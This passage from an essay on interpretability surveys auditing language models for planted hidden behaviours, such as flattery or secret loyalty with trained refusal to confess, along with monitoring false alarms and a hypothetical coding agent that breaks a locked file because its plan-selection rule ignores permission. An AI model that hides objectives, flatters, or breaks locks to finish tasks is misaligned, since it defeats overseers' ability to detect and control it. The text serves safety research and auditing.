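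The DeepMind team decided to give basic research on sparse autoencoders a lower priority. They still expected dictionaries to be useful for exploring puzzling behaviour, but not to transform the field. A single direction detected harmful intent almost perfectly, so their results don't count against linear features. But a researcher has to know what to look for before training a probe, whereas a list of features was originally attractive because it might reveal dangers nobody had thought of.

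### Searching for planted behaviours

An audit tests that advantage more directly, because the auditor doesn't know what is wrong. *Reference Feature Atlases for Mechanistic Auditing of Language Models* (2026) describes earlier exercises in which auditors used behavioural tests, data analysis and sparse autoencoders to look for a model's hidden objective. In one, run by Samuel Marks and others in 2025, searching the training data by meaning was a good alternative to the autoencoder.

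In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) ran a much larger test. They trained each of 56 versions of Llama 3.3 70B to have one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattery or a secret loyalty to a country, and not to confess to it. Another language model, Claude Haiku 4.5, then audited them. It could always chat with the model, and in most conditions it had one extra tool. It audited each model 16 times with each tool, and an audit succeeded if any of its ten final guesses was right.

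With chat alone, the auditor succeeded in 35.5% of audits. The best extra tool raised the rate to 58.0% without needing access to activations. It used a helper model to write many varied openings, which the audited model continued as plain text. The sparse autoencoder helped little on any type of model. Some other tools that use activations did better, and on one of the easier groups of models the five tools of this kind raised the success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% on average. But steering the models towards honesty lowered the overall rate to 22.3%. Steering was also unreliable in other experiments.

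This tested one way of using a dictionary. The tool listed the 50 most active features at each token while the model processed 50 general prompts, so it could easily have missed a behaviour that appears only in special circumstances. Sheshadri and colleagues also found that an auditor may use a tool too little, fail to separate useful evidence from noise, or fail to draw the right conclusion. A skilled person might have done better with the same features. Even so, a list of features is not much use against unexpected dangers if it reveals a hidden behaviour only to someone who already suspects it.

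In their November 2026 review, Barez and colleagues conclude that the usefulness of interpretability for safety is still disputed, and that it should be one safeguard among several. They list sparse autoencoders among the promising methods for monitoring a model in use. For audits before release, they recommend behavioural tests, probes and automated auditors instead. They warn that a partial analysis can create false confidence. If researchers examine 30% of a model's computation and find no circuit for deception, there may still be one in the other 70%. Barez and colleagues therefore ask researchers to state how much they examined, for example by saying that they found no such circuit among the 10% of connections that mattered most.

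Even a thorough analysis can turn out to be incomplete. Barez and colleagues give the example of small networks trained on group operations, a kind of abstract arithmetic. These networks are far simpler than a commercial language model. One team explained the algorithm these networks use in 2023, a second argued in 2024 that the explanation was incomplete and offered another, and in 2025 a third found that both were incomplete.

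### What an auditor would have to examine

To explain a single pass through a network, an auditor would need features for every layer, the weights that connect them, and whatever the dictionaries leave out. Barez and colleagues point out that a dictionary may reproduce the activations by a different algorithm from the network's own, so reproducing them is not enough. Dictionaries that link several layers address part of this problem, but training them for a model with 9 billion parameters can already take thousands of hours of computing on specialised chips.

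When a network computes over many steps, the auditor also has to follow what it carries from one step to the next. The Sokoban network builds its plans gradually, so an early snapshot could miss a route it later follows. A language model carries information forward in the text it writes, and one that uses tools also receives new information from them. In the database incident, the features were unremarkable until the search results arrived. Some newer language models, such as Mamba, also keep an internal state that they update as they process text, and researchers know little about how such states store information.

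Monitoring every step can cause many false alarms. If an alarm based on features goes off wrongly for one token in 1,000, independently each time, it will interrupt 63% of harmless answers that are 1,000 tokens long. A less sensitive alarm would interrupt fewer harmless answers, but would also miss more real problems.

When the search runs outside the network, even a perfect account of the network leaves out the comparison that decides what the system does. Suppose a program searches for ways to finish a coding task and uses a network to estimate each plan's chance of success. Plans that leave a locked file alone average 0.70 and plans that break the lock average 0.75, so the program breaks the lock. The network may contain no feature for wanting to break the lock, and its estimates may be perfectly accurate. The fault is in the program's rule, which picks the highest average regardless of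 whether the action is permitted.

An auditor of such a program would have to examine what the estimates measure, the rule for choosing between plans, and the tree of plans that the search explored. Features could still help. If the network has a reliable feature for breaking a lock, the program could check it in every situation the search reaches and discard the plans in which it is active. But the auditor would also have to consider how long the search runs, because a longer search can change the system's choices while the network and its features stay the same. This happened on the puzzles that Leela's network solves but Leela gets wrong after searching longer.
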